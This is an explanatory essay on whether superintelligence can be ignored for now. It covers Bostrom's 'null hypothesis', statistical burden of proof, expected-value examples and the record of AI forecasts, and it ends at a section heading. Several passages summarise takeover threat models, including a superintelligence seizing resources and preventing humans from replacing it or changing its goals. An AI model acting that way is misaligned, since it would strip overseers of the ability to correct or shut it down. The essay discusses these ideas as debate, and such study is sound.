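# The null hypothesis that superintelligence can be ignored for now

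## What does it mean to ignore superintelligence by default?

The null hypothesis about superintelligence is the view that "we can for the time being safely or reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the view this name at the end of his preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also calls it the "default view". By superintelligence he means any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it can only play chess.

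In the preface to his book, Bostrom writes that many of its points are probably wrong, and that he has likely missed considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. He claims only that the alternatives in the literature are "substantially worse", including the default view that we can ignore superintelligence for now. A critic who finds even a large mistake in the book has therefore not yet shown that the default view is right. But the preface only asserts this ranking, so the argument for it has to come from the chapters.

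### The sentence, word by word

Bostrom's sentence is worth analysing because it contains several claims of very different strength. He does not analyse it himself, so the reading below is not his.

The null hypothesis is that superintelligence can be ignored for the time being, with no set end date. This is a much weaker claim than that superintelligence will never matter. Someone who holds the null hypothesis accepts that ignoring superintelligence may one day be a mistake, so they should explain how anyone would recognise when that day has come.

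Ignoring superintelligence safely means that no harm comes of it, whereas ignoring it reasonably means that the present evidence justifies the choice, however things turn out. A driver who leaves the seat belt off and gets home unhurt has ignored a risk safely but not reasonably. A homeowner on a hilltop who declines flood insurance has chosen reasonably, even if a freak storm later fills the cellar. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) joins the two adverbs with "or", so a defender of the view needs only one of them, and "reasonably" is much easier to defend. Nobody in 2014 could know that neglect would do no harm, but one could at least argue that the evidence did not yet call for anything else.

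"Ignore" can mean making no forecast about superintelligence, funding no research on it, or giving it no weight in policy. A ministry might pay for a yearly survey of experts on superintelligence and still write its AI policy as if superintelligence would never come. That ministry holds the default view only if "ignore" has the third meaning.

On any of these readings, the view is a claim about what to do, whereas a null hypothesis in statistics is a claim about how things are, for instance that a drug has no effect on blood pressure. "Superintelligence will not arrive this century" is also a claim about how things are. A person can believe it and still reject the default view, just as people who expect no fire this year keep a smoke alarm. Bostrom, for example, writes that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew that it had only a "moderately small probability"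 of coming true.

### What there is to ignore

Human-level AI is a machine that can do about everything a person can do intellectually, such as a program that could do an accountant's desk work one week and a physicist's the next. The wording varies across surveys. In those Bostrom drew on, it was a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines that improve machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. For example, a program might improve its own learning method and then find the next improvement in a month instead of a year. Good thought such a machine would be the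 last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose such a risk, as would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* briefly maps the book's reasoning. There are several technical routes to superintelligence, and intelligent systems can help build better ones, so its arrival this century is a serious possibility. It could then take control of the Earth's resources. High intelligence would not guarantee humane goals, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis). Almost any final goal is also easier to reach with more resources, so systems with very different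 goals would probably all seek them (his instrumental convergence thesis). Together, these premises lead to a takeover in which humans lose everything they depend on, even if nobody intended it.

Bostrom calls superintelligence "somewhat likely" this century and says his argument does not depend on being close to a breakthrough. The default view he was attacking is therefore not the same as doubting short forecasts.

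Two terms from probability also recur in the dispute. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. For example, a doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a disease starts at 1% before seeing the test result. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5.

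### Three versions of the view

People who say that superintelligence can wait may mean any of three things.

1. Superintelligence is too unlikely, or too distant, to matter.
2. It is too early to act. Whatever the chances, nobody can yet do anything useful about it.
3. Attention has better uses. Something useful may be possible, but the same money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

People easily shift from one of these claims to another in conversation, which is a problem because different evidence bears on each. Only the claim that superintelligence is too unlikely or distant to worry about now depends on a low probability or a late arrival date.

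Suppose a donor, Anna, has $10 million to give away. She thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a one in ten chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. That makes a 3% chance of catastrophe, or 240 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Suppose also that research on controlling superintelligence is so undeveloped that spending $10 million on it now would cut this risk by one part in a million. Anna's gift would then save 240 lives in expectation. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the same gift would save 2,000 lives, so she gives to the health charity without lowering her 30% estimate. She would make the same choice if she were persuaded to raise the estimate to 60%, because the research would still save only 480 lives in expectation.

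Anna could also conclude that it is too early to act. Suppose the same research would be a hundred times as productive in 2050, when engineers know what sort of machine they are dealing with, and 5 of her 30 percentage points fall before that year. If she waits, her money does nothing in the cases before 2050. In the later cases the expected toll is 200 million deaths, and her $10 million would cut it by one part in 10,000, saving 20,000 lives. Spending now would save 240, so on these figures she should wait.

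This conclusion depends heavily on the figures chosen. If $10 million today cut the risk by one part in 100,000, the research would save 2,400 lives, more than the health charity would. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Still, the case shows that a high estimate of the probability is compatible with ignoring superintelligence, as long as one is pessimistic enough about present research.

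### Who held the view, and who thought it refuted

In the years just after the book appeared, the professional bodies of AI research came close to stating the default view outright. In 2016 the White House asked the public for information about AI, ahead of a report on the subject. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects excerpts from the replies. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of superintelligence and had sent in a submission of its own. It warned readers that the excerpts lose some nuance.)

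The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, wrote in a submission that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. It said that successes on narrow problems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, had created a false impression that machines had general intelligence, and it did not want research curtailed because of "false perceptions of threat". But it also called for urgent research to make AI safer and more robust, and asked the government to consider limits on automated decisions too fast or too numerous for people to monitor. It seems to have set superintelligence aside because it considered losing control of an AI system "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". If that is right, ordinary safety engineering will be enough. But Bostrom writes in his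 preface that people would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its goals.

The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) wrote that most experts agreed superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". It added that exaggerated beliefs about AI are themselves harmful, because people may rely carelessly on weak systems and then turn against the research when those systems disappoint them.

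Neither excerpt cites a survey for what most researchers thought. The surveys that Bostrom summarises had small samples that may not have been representative, and he warns against reading much into them. The median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little weight to late dates. "Decades away" fits these estimates, so the ACM group and Bostrom were not very far apart on timing, though they drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

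Groups outside the field were blunter. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language in the absence of "quantifiable risk". The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines could become sentient. That objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition, which leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

Miles Brundage, then a science policy researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He found that the book succeeded in "demolishing" the null hypothesis that superintelligence can be ignored for now. He wrote that critics who pointed to the limits of present AI had missed the argument. Highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but keeping them safe looked hard enough to justify serious research at once.

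Brundage paraphrases the null hypothesis as the view that the future risks of AI "need not be taken seriously today". Refuting that view establishes little, because someone can take a risk seriously, fund a little research on it, and spend nearly everything on something else. Brundage credits Bostrom with showing that an intelligence explosion deserves strong consideration and research now, but he stops short of endorsing Bostrom's further claim that this is the "essential task of our age". He also finds few concrete proposals in the book's closing chapters. Someone who thinks attention is better directed elsewhere could accept most of the review.

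Brundage also reports three doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules. He thought there was no single place to improve it, so he saw no plausible way for one project to pull vastly ahead of the rest of the world.

In a commentary on Bostrom's book, the researcher Katja Grace questioned his model of growth. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). At a "crossover point", the system itself becomes the main source of that effort. If its effort then grows in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises just as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a constant rate.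 Grace used funding as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more of it strongly speeds up a technology. If more human effort helps so little, a large increase in machine effort might also help less than expected, though funding is a rough measure of either kind of effort.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI research might reach a limit because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially. The same limit might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Computers might then match humans and have faster access to knowledge without ever going far beyond them. Bengio called this a hypothesis and said nobody knew enough to do more than guess. He has since prominently warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

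These doubts support the default view to different degrees. If Bengio's wall exists, there may be no superintelligence to worry about. Hanson and Grace cast doubt on a sudden takeover by one project, but the whole world could still reach superintelligence together and more slowly. Their doubts lend some support to the claim that it is too early to act, because a slower path would give people longer to respond, but they do little to show that superintelligence is unlikely.

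Few researchers now believe literally that superintelligence can be ignored for now. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which is sceptical of the doom scenario, credits Bostrom's book more than any other with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Even those who regard AI as a normal technology now argue against superintelligence at length.

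## Does calling it a null hypothesis settle who must prove what?

In statistics, a null hypothesis is the claim that researchers keep unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The statisticians who developed hypothesis testing never gave it enough authority to put the whole burden of proof on its opponents, although the name suggests that people who worry about superintelligence carry that burden.

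### How a null hypothesis works

The term comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, whose best-known example is a test of Muriel Bristol's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* explains that a single cup would have settled little, because she had a 50% chance of guessing right. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956, reprinted from a 1935 book) describes a better test, in which the taster gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them.

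The null hypothesis is that she cannot taste any difference. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser would sort them all correctly about 1.4% of the time. Fisher ignored results that luck alone would produce more than 5% of the time. A perfect score therefore counts against the null hypothesis, but getting three of the four right for each kind does not, because a guesser does at least that well about 24% of the time.

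If she gets three out of four, the experimenter has not shown that she was guessing. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis "is never proved or established, but is possibly disproved", and this one experiment has only failed to disprove it.

Fisher also required a null hypothesis to be exact. "She cannot taste the difference" qualifies because it fixes the probability of every possible score, whereas "she can taste the difference" leaves out how often she would be right. The default view that we can ignore superintelligence for now is also too inexact, because nobody can work out from it how capable the AI systems of 2014 or 2050 should be. Bostrom put "null hypothesis" in quotation marks, and it is best read as a metaphor.

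Fisher's tests involved only the null hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, brought in its rivals as well. They doubted that any test based on probability could show whether one particular hypothesis was true, and looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour". One such rule is to calculate some number from the data and reject the hypothesis whenever the number exceeds a cutoff. People who follow the rule do not learn whether they are right this time. They can know, though, that over many tests they will reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times. (Later writers dispute that Neyman thought of tests only in this way. *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) calls that picture of him "largely a fable".)

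If the null hypothesis is "there is no danger", rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and keeping it when it is false is a miss. With the same data, a stricter cutoff means fewer false alarms but more misses. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing the cutoff to an old problem about how many judges' votes a court should need for a conviction. The answer depends on whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to free a guilty one, which in turn depends on whether the sentence is death or a fine. They said that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

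The choice of null hypothesis already reflects part of that decision. A tester usually first limits how often they will wrongly reject the null hypothesis. A drug regulator who fears poisoning patients more than losing a good medicine will therefore start from "this drug is harmful" and make the manufacturer refute it. Similarly, anyone who thinks overlooking a real danger from superintelligence would be worse than a false alarm has grounds for making the danger the null hypothesis.

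There is also no long run of superintelligences over which to count errors. A government could get a long run of sorts by applying one rule to every warning it receives about a new technology, but that rule would also have to suit pesticides and reactors.

### What the absence of superintelligence in 2014 could show

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. Suppose the tea-taster gets only four cups, two of each kind. There are six ways to choose two cups out of four, so a guesser gets a perfect score one time in six, far above Fisher's 5%. Even someone who is never wrong would fail to reach significance. The test therefore has zero power, and failing it is no evidence that she can't tell the cups apart.

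Most weak tests are less obviously weak than that. Fisher considered a version with eight cups in which a coin toss decides how to prepare each one. A guesser gets seven or more right 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time, so seven is a passing score. But a taster with a real ability to identify three cups in four would pass only 37% of the time. Fisher called an experiment's ability to detect such skill its "sensitiveness" and noted that adding cups increases it. With twelve cups, six of each kind, she could misidentify one cup of each kind and still pass.

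Fisher's 5% threshold was partly a way to screen out weak experiments. According to *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a result that fell short of the threshold showed that the experiment was too weak to be much use by itself.

How powerful a test of superintelligence was it, then, to look around in 2014 and see nothing close? Let H1 be the hypothesis that superintelligence is out of reach by 2100, and H2 the hypothesis that it is within reach by then. Suppose someone starts at even odds. If H1 is true, they are certain to see no system close to superintelligence in 2014. If H2 is true, they will very probably see the same thing, since 86 years remain. Call that probability 0.95. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of H1 after looking is

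(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5 / 0.975 ≈ 0.51.

So the observation raises the probability of H1 from 50% to about 51%. As a test, it had a power of only 5%, because even if superintelligence had been on its way, there was only a one in twenty chance that the world would have looked different in 2014.

A sceptic can challenge the assumed figure of 0.95 by arguing that a technology that was going to arrive within the century should already have had visible forerunners in 2014. If the chance of seeing nothing close under H2 was only 0.5, the probability of H1 rises to 67%. The argument is reasonable, but the sceptic has to say which forerunners were missing and why they should have appeared so early. The same observation would be stronger evidence for H1 at a later date. If nobody is close in 2090, and the chance of that under H2 was only 20%, someone who started at even odds should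 put H1 at 83%.

### How much evidence is enough?

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between false alarms and misses to the investigator. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this makes moral judgement part of science itself. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now discuss this as inductive risk.

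Rudner also brought up the Manhattan Project physicists, who built the first atomic bomb. He wanted to know what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction they had required before going ahead, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

A little algebra shows what follows when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of acting when it is not, and *M* the extra loss from failing to act when it is. Acting is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

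*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If ignoring a real danger and acting on a false alarm are equally bad, one should act once the danger is more likely than not. If ignoring a real danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone 95% sure that there is no danger would then still have good reason to act.

But *M* includes only the losses that acting would have prevented. The donor Anna's $10 million, for example, could prevent only a millionth of the expected deaths. If nobody knows how to avert a disaster, *M* can be small even when the disaster is enormous. So Rudner's argument works better against people who think superintelligence is too unlikely to matter than against those who think it is too early to do anything useful.

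The main objection to Rudner is that he confuses belief with decision. On this view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. An insurer, a ministry and a donor may all need the same estimate, but a mistake would harm each of them differently, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis could suit them all. Rudner knew of this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still made a value judgement.

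That reply looks weak. A person can be 5% confident of rain without having accepted a further hypothesis about their own confidence. The philosopher of science John Norton writes in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper "establishes no such thing" as its title claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the argument is flawed but defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Advisers are a harder case. An adviser may think that a risk lies between 2% and 10%, while the minister wants to hear either "low" or "negligible". The adviser then has to consider what would happen if the minister relied on the wrong word.

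The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the default view, which is about what to do. The harm an error would do counts whether scientists weigh it when they accept a hypothesis or someone weighs it later when deciding how to act. But keeping belief separate from decision does rule out some bad reasoning, such as thinking superintelligence more likely because failing to foresee it would be terrible, or less likely because alarm about it does harm.

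### Häggström's case against "vulgopopperianism"

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has made the most direct attack on the idea that doubters win by default. Häggström (2017) calls this mistake "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. Popper's followers like to illustrate the point with the claim "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans proves. The reverse is true of "at least one swan is not white", since a black swan proves it but a fruitless search never quite refutes it.

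Häggström doesn't dispute any of this. He criticizes people who know some Popper and find a similar asymmetry in every dispute, always to the disadvantage of the hypothesis they dislike. They put all or nearly all of the burden of proof on the other side and take their own hypothesis for granted until someone conclusively disproves it. He says he often met this habit in debates with people who deny climate change.

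His main example is a seminar that Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist, and Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist, gave in Gothenburg in 2016. They spent much of it attacking Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Häggström's own book, *Here Be Dragons*. By his account, the three of them agreed on a great deal. None of them thought that human intelligence needed a divine spark, or that evolution had come anywhere near the best possible mind when it produced the human brain. They accepted that some arrangement of matter would be far more intelligent than people are. What remained in dispute was whether human technology could find such an arrangement by 2100, and it was Häggström who set this out as a choice between H1 and H2. (His H2 adds the condition that progress continues unhampered.)

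Häggström thinks neither hypothesis is obviously more plausible at the start, so both sides owe reasons. He says Dubhashi and Lappin treated superintelligence like the black swan, so that only someone who built one could refute H1, and until then they could take H1 to be correct. By his account, they dismissed all evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, proposed scanning a human brain and copying its computational structure onto faster hardware. Häggström complains that they rejected the whole idea as soon as they had mentioned one possible complication.

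Häggström then imagines the opposite sceptic, who dislikes H1. This sceptic says that if superintelligence is out of reach, something must be keeping it out of reach, and somebody should show what that is. It might be a theorem that no algorithm can do better than a blind search through an astronomically large space of designs. Until someone demonstrates such an obstacle, the sceptic says, H2 stands, and the arguments for H1 show only that it is logically possible. Häggström presents this position only to show that it is exactly as arbitrary as the one he heard at the seminar. Yoshua Bengio's wall of complexity, which Brundage quotes, would be the kind of obstacle this sceptic asks for if anyone could show that it exists.

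The swan comparison has a further weakness that Häggström does not mention. H1 and H2 both specify a date, so by 2100 everyone will know which was true. Before then, only the arrival of superintelligence would refute H1. People who wait for that evidence before taking the danger seriously will get it too late to prepare.

The argument resumed on Facebook in 2017. Someone asked Dubhashi whether even a fairly small probability of H2 might deserve attention, since human survival could be at stake. He answered sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroying the world. Häggström replied that there was a crucial difference, because physicists had given strong arguments that CERN's collider was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, notably in a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo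 Mangano. Nobody had written a comparable paper for superintelligence, he said, and Dubhashi had only an "intuitive hunch" that the probability was small.

Dubhashi then asked whether we must compute the probability of every crazy scenario before saying that other things are more pressing. Yet in the same discussion he told Häggström that everybody already granted the logical possibility of superintelligence, and asked, "But where is your evidence?" Häggström thought this revealed a double standard, because Dubhashi wanted evidence for H2 beyond logical possibility but had just declined to supply any for H1.

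This is one party's account of a quarrel, and what the two men published is better than what Häggström reports of their seminar. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, do write that much of the argument for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". But they also give reasons for doubting H2:

- Moore's law describes the growth of computer hardware, and does not show that AI will improve at the same rate.
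- Nearly all the recent successes of deep learning came on narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data.
- The learning algorithms of the time did not improve themselves in the loop that I. J. Good had imagined.
- Researchers had mapped nearly all the neural wiring of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about its simple brain.

They conclude from this that the probability of a singularity (their word for an intelligence explosion) is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future".

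These are real reasons, so the charge that Dubhashi and Lappin simply assumed H1 does not fit their article. It is less clear that the reasons support "exceedingly small", since they mostly describe the methods of 2017, and under H2 researchers have more than eighty years to find others. Dubhashi and Lappin also say that it is hard to compute a meaningful estimate of the probability. We can know that a probability is tiny without knowing its value, as with the chance of winning a lottery, but only because we know how lotteries work. They add, without citing a survey, that most leading AI researchers share their view. In the comments under his post, Häggström pointed to surveys that he took to show otherwise, and said that he had no strong opinion about which hypothesis was true.

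Their article also moves between all three versions of the default view. They call superintelligence improbable, but they also say that AI is too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly or work out a response, which would mean it is too early to act. They contrast AI with climate change and gene editing, where the science is good enough to do both. And they urge governments to attend to the jobs that automation threatens, which is a claim about better uses of attention.

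Häggström had dealt with a related complaint some years earlier. The mathematician David Sumpter wrote a guest post for Häggström's blog, *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013). In reply, Häggström (2013) discussed whether a hypothesis is unscientific if nobody can test it directly today. He pointed out that climate scientists routinely make such claims about the future, deriving them from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect, and that nobody serious calls this unscientific. He admitted that climate forecasts are incomparably better supported than forecasts of an intelligence explosion. That is a large concession, but claims about superintelligence can be poorly supported without being unscientific.

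### The case for putting the burden on those who warn

Richard Whately's idea of presumption supports the doubters better than the swan analogy does. Whately, a nineteenth-century logician and archbishop, wrote that some positions have a presumption in their favor, meaning that they stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against them. An accused person is innocent until proved guilty, and someone who holds a piece of land keeps it until a rival proves a better claim. He thought existing institutions deserve the same treatment, so whoever wants to change them has to make the case.

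Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on safety, expressed a similar view about catastrophes in an online discussion. He said that when someone proposes a mechanism by which the world might end, the burden of proof is on them. He was responding to the claim that advanced AI would be more dangerous than anything before it even if it did what its operators intended, and he thought such a bold claim needed equally thorough support.

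A good practical reason for such a rule is that people can invent ways for the world to end much faster than anyone can investigate them. Dubhashi's question about crazy scenarios is fair if read as asking which ones to investigate first. There is also a logical reason, which is that catastrophe requires more than H2. Machines must also gain power quickly, their goals must conflict with ours, and we must fail to stop them. If H2 had a probability of 50%, and each of those three steps had a probability of 50% given the ones before, the probability of all four together would be about 6%. Someone can therefore agree with Häggström that H1 and H2 start on an equal footing, and still ask for more evidence from a person who predicts catastrophe.

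But a burden of proof can be a rule about what to believe, how to conduct a debate, or what policy to adopt, and these reasons support some of those rules more strongly than others.

The presumption fails as a rule about belief. Whately himself said that a presumption does not mean "a preponderance of probability in its favour". A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but has no reason to believe the defendant is innocent. Someone who concludes that superintelligence is improbable because nobody has proved that it is coming is arguing from ignorance, an old fallacy that Walton's *Burden of Proof* discusses alongside the burden of proof. Ngo's remark can be read more charitably as saying that predictions of the world's end deserve a low prior, but that is a factual claim that needs evidence. The person he was arguing with denied it in this case. He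 said that humanity's capacity to damage itself has grown with its power and that superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything yet, so the prediction just continued an existing trend.

The burden of proof makes much more sense in debate. People who make a startling claim should give reasons for it, and nobody has to refute it before hearing them. But once someone has given reasons, others have to answer them. Bostrom had written a book of such reasons by 2014, so a critic could fairly call them bad but could not fairly say that there were none.

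In policy, both sides can claim the presumption, because it is hard to say which arrangement is the existing one. A government that wants to restrict AI research would change the rules under which researchers now work, so on Whately's principle it has to justify the restriction. But a company that wants to build a superintelligence would change a world in which nothing is more intelligent than people, and that looks like a much bigger change. The amount of proof required should also depend on the proposal. A worldwide ban on AI research would need a much stronger case than a few grants for safety research would.

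### Priors instead of defaults

Bayesian reasoning has no default hypothesis. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, evidence raises or lowers it, and no hypothesis is accepted just because its rival hasn't been proven. Evidence can also favour the null hypothesis, which Fisher's method does not allow. *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes Fisher's verdict that the Bayesian approach is "founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected".

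His distrust had much to do with priors, and the example of 2014 shows why they cause trouble. A person who began at 99% for H1 and saw nothing close to superintelligence that year would end at just over 99%. Someone who began at 10% would end at 10.5%. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, yet they disagree almost as much as before. Nearly all of their disagreement comes from their priors, so they have to defend those priors.

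That applies to even odds too. Treating H1 and H2 as equally likely gives each 50%, but that figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are divided into arrival by 2100, arrival between 2100 and 2200, and arrival later or never, treating all three as equally likely gives H2 only 33%. Splitting the years before 2100 into two periods as well makes four possibilities and brings H2 back to 50%. Häggström's demand that both sides give reasons is sound, but it does not require starting at 50%. A prior needs support from something outside the argument, such as how often comparable technologies have arrived when people predicted them.

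## What do base rates and failed predictions support?

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. If one in five new restaurants closes within a year, 20% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that a new restaurant will close, if you know nothing else about it. The strongest argument for the default view applies the same reasoning to forecasts. People have long predicted thinking machines and the end of the world, and they have usually been wrong.

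Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, begin their case studies with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research started as a field. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not. Disappointed funders withdrew in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, leading to what researchers call AI winters.

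Predictions of doom have done no better. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Someone who warns that superintelligence may destroy humanity is predicting both a thinking machine and a catastrophe, so a sceptic can cite the poor record of both kinds of prediction against them.

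### What the record of AI predictions contains

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined the record more systematically. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if they gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. A few forecasters had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he used their dates unchanged.

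The forecasts disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common, but 34 of the 95 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date twenty years away lets researchers claim that their work matters soon, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives so that it can save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

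Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the supposed match between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that a misunderstanding about the meaning of data he had coded led to a false conclusion in the paper. The mistake seems to affect only who counted as an expert, so the cluster of 34 forecasts should still hold.

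The comparison with failed forecasts has a different problem. A forecast made in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so only fairly short forecasts could enter the failed group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also points out that Armstrong and Sotala compared failed forecasts with all forecasts, which is not the same as comparing old forecasts with new ones. (AI Impacts is a research project that studies the future of AI.)

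AI Impacts' reanalysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found that the six forecasts from before 1980, as a group, probably predicted a shorter wait for AI than later forecasts did. It also found that people who predict AI in public name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, as one would expect if those who think AI is near are the most likely to announce it. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 computer scientists, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts notes that this group was apparently more pessimistic than the six public forecasters, and ten times as large. So Simon was a poor guide to what his colleagues believed, and the impression that experts have always promised AI in twenty years comes partly from which experts people remember.

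The failures give good reason to distrust confident announcements that AI is close, but weaker support for the view that it is far away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain of *any* date for AI, because experts judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody who predicts the first human-level AI gets that kind of practice. MIRI contrasts AI forecasters with astronomers, who can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Critics who are sure that superintelligence will not come before 2100 also lack this practice, as Simon did.

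### Why "nothing dramatic will happen" scores so well

Someone who answers every bold prediction with "no, it won't" will usually be right, because most proposed inventions don't change the world and most feared disasters don't happen. The rule sometimes fails. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. But a person who followed the rule through the whole twentieth century would probably have been right more often than most futurists.

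The essayist Scott Alexander explained what is wrong with such a record in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). One of his examples is a security guard in a building that hardly anyone robs. The guard learns to treat every noise as the wind and is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job just as well.

Alexander also imagines an island whose volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Advisers who always tell the queen that it won't erupt have about a 61% chance of getting through 500 years without a mistake. Now suppose a better adviser can read the lava. She warns of every eruption, but she also raises 19 false alarms in a thousand years. She is right in about 98.1% of years, compared with 99.9% for her rivals. If the queen promotes whoever has the best record, she will end up with advisers who won't warn her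 when the volcano is about to erupt.

The rivals' advice carries no information, because they would give it whether or not an eruption was coming. By Bayes' theorem, it should not change the queen's estimate. Alexander also worries that if she starts out 99.9% sure there will be no eruption and consults several experts who all privately follow the same rule, she may take their agreement as fresh evidence and become 99.999% sure. Similarly, a policymaker who hears many AI researchers dismiss superintelligence should ask how many of them have looked into it.

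In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people have a good reason to want rules like these, because in some places they give an answer that is almost always right, and sometimes that is all you need. Alexander's objection also doesn't make the base rate wrong. On the island, one in a thousand is still the right starting estimate for an eruption, and the good adviser's alarm raises it only to one in twenty. By the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against misses, the queen should then evacuate if staying for a real eruption would be more than 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing.

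Alexander simply tells us how often the volcano erupts, though. Nobody can look up the corresponding figure for superintelligence.

### Three reference classes

To get a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, which is the group of cases to compare with. Superintelligence belongs to many such groups, and their base rates vary widely.

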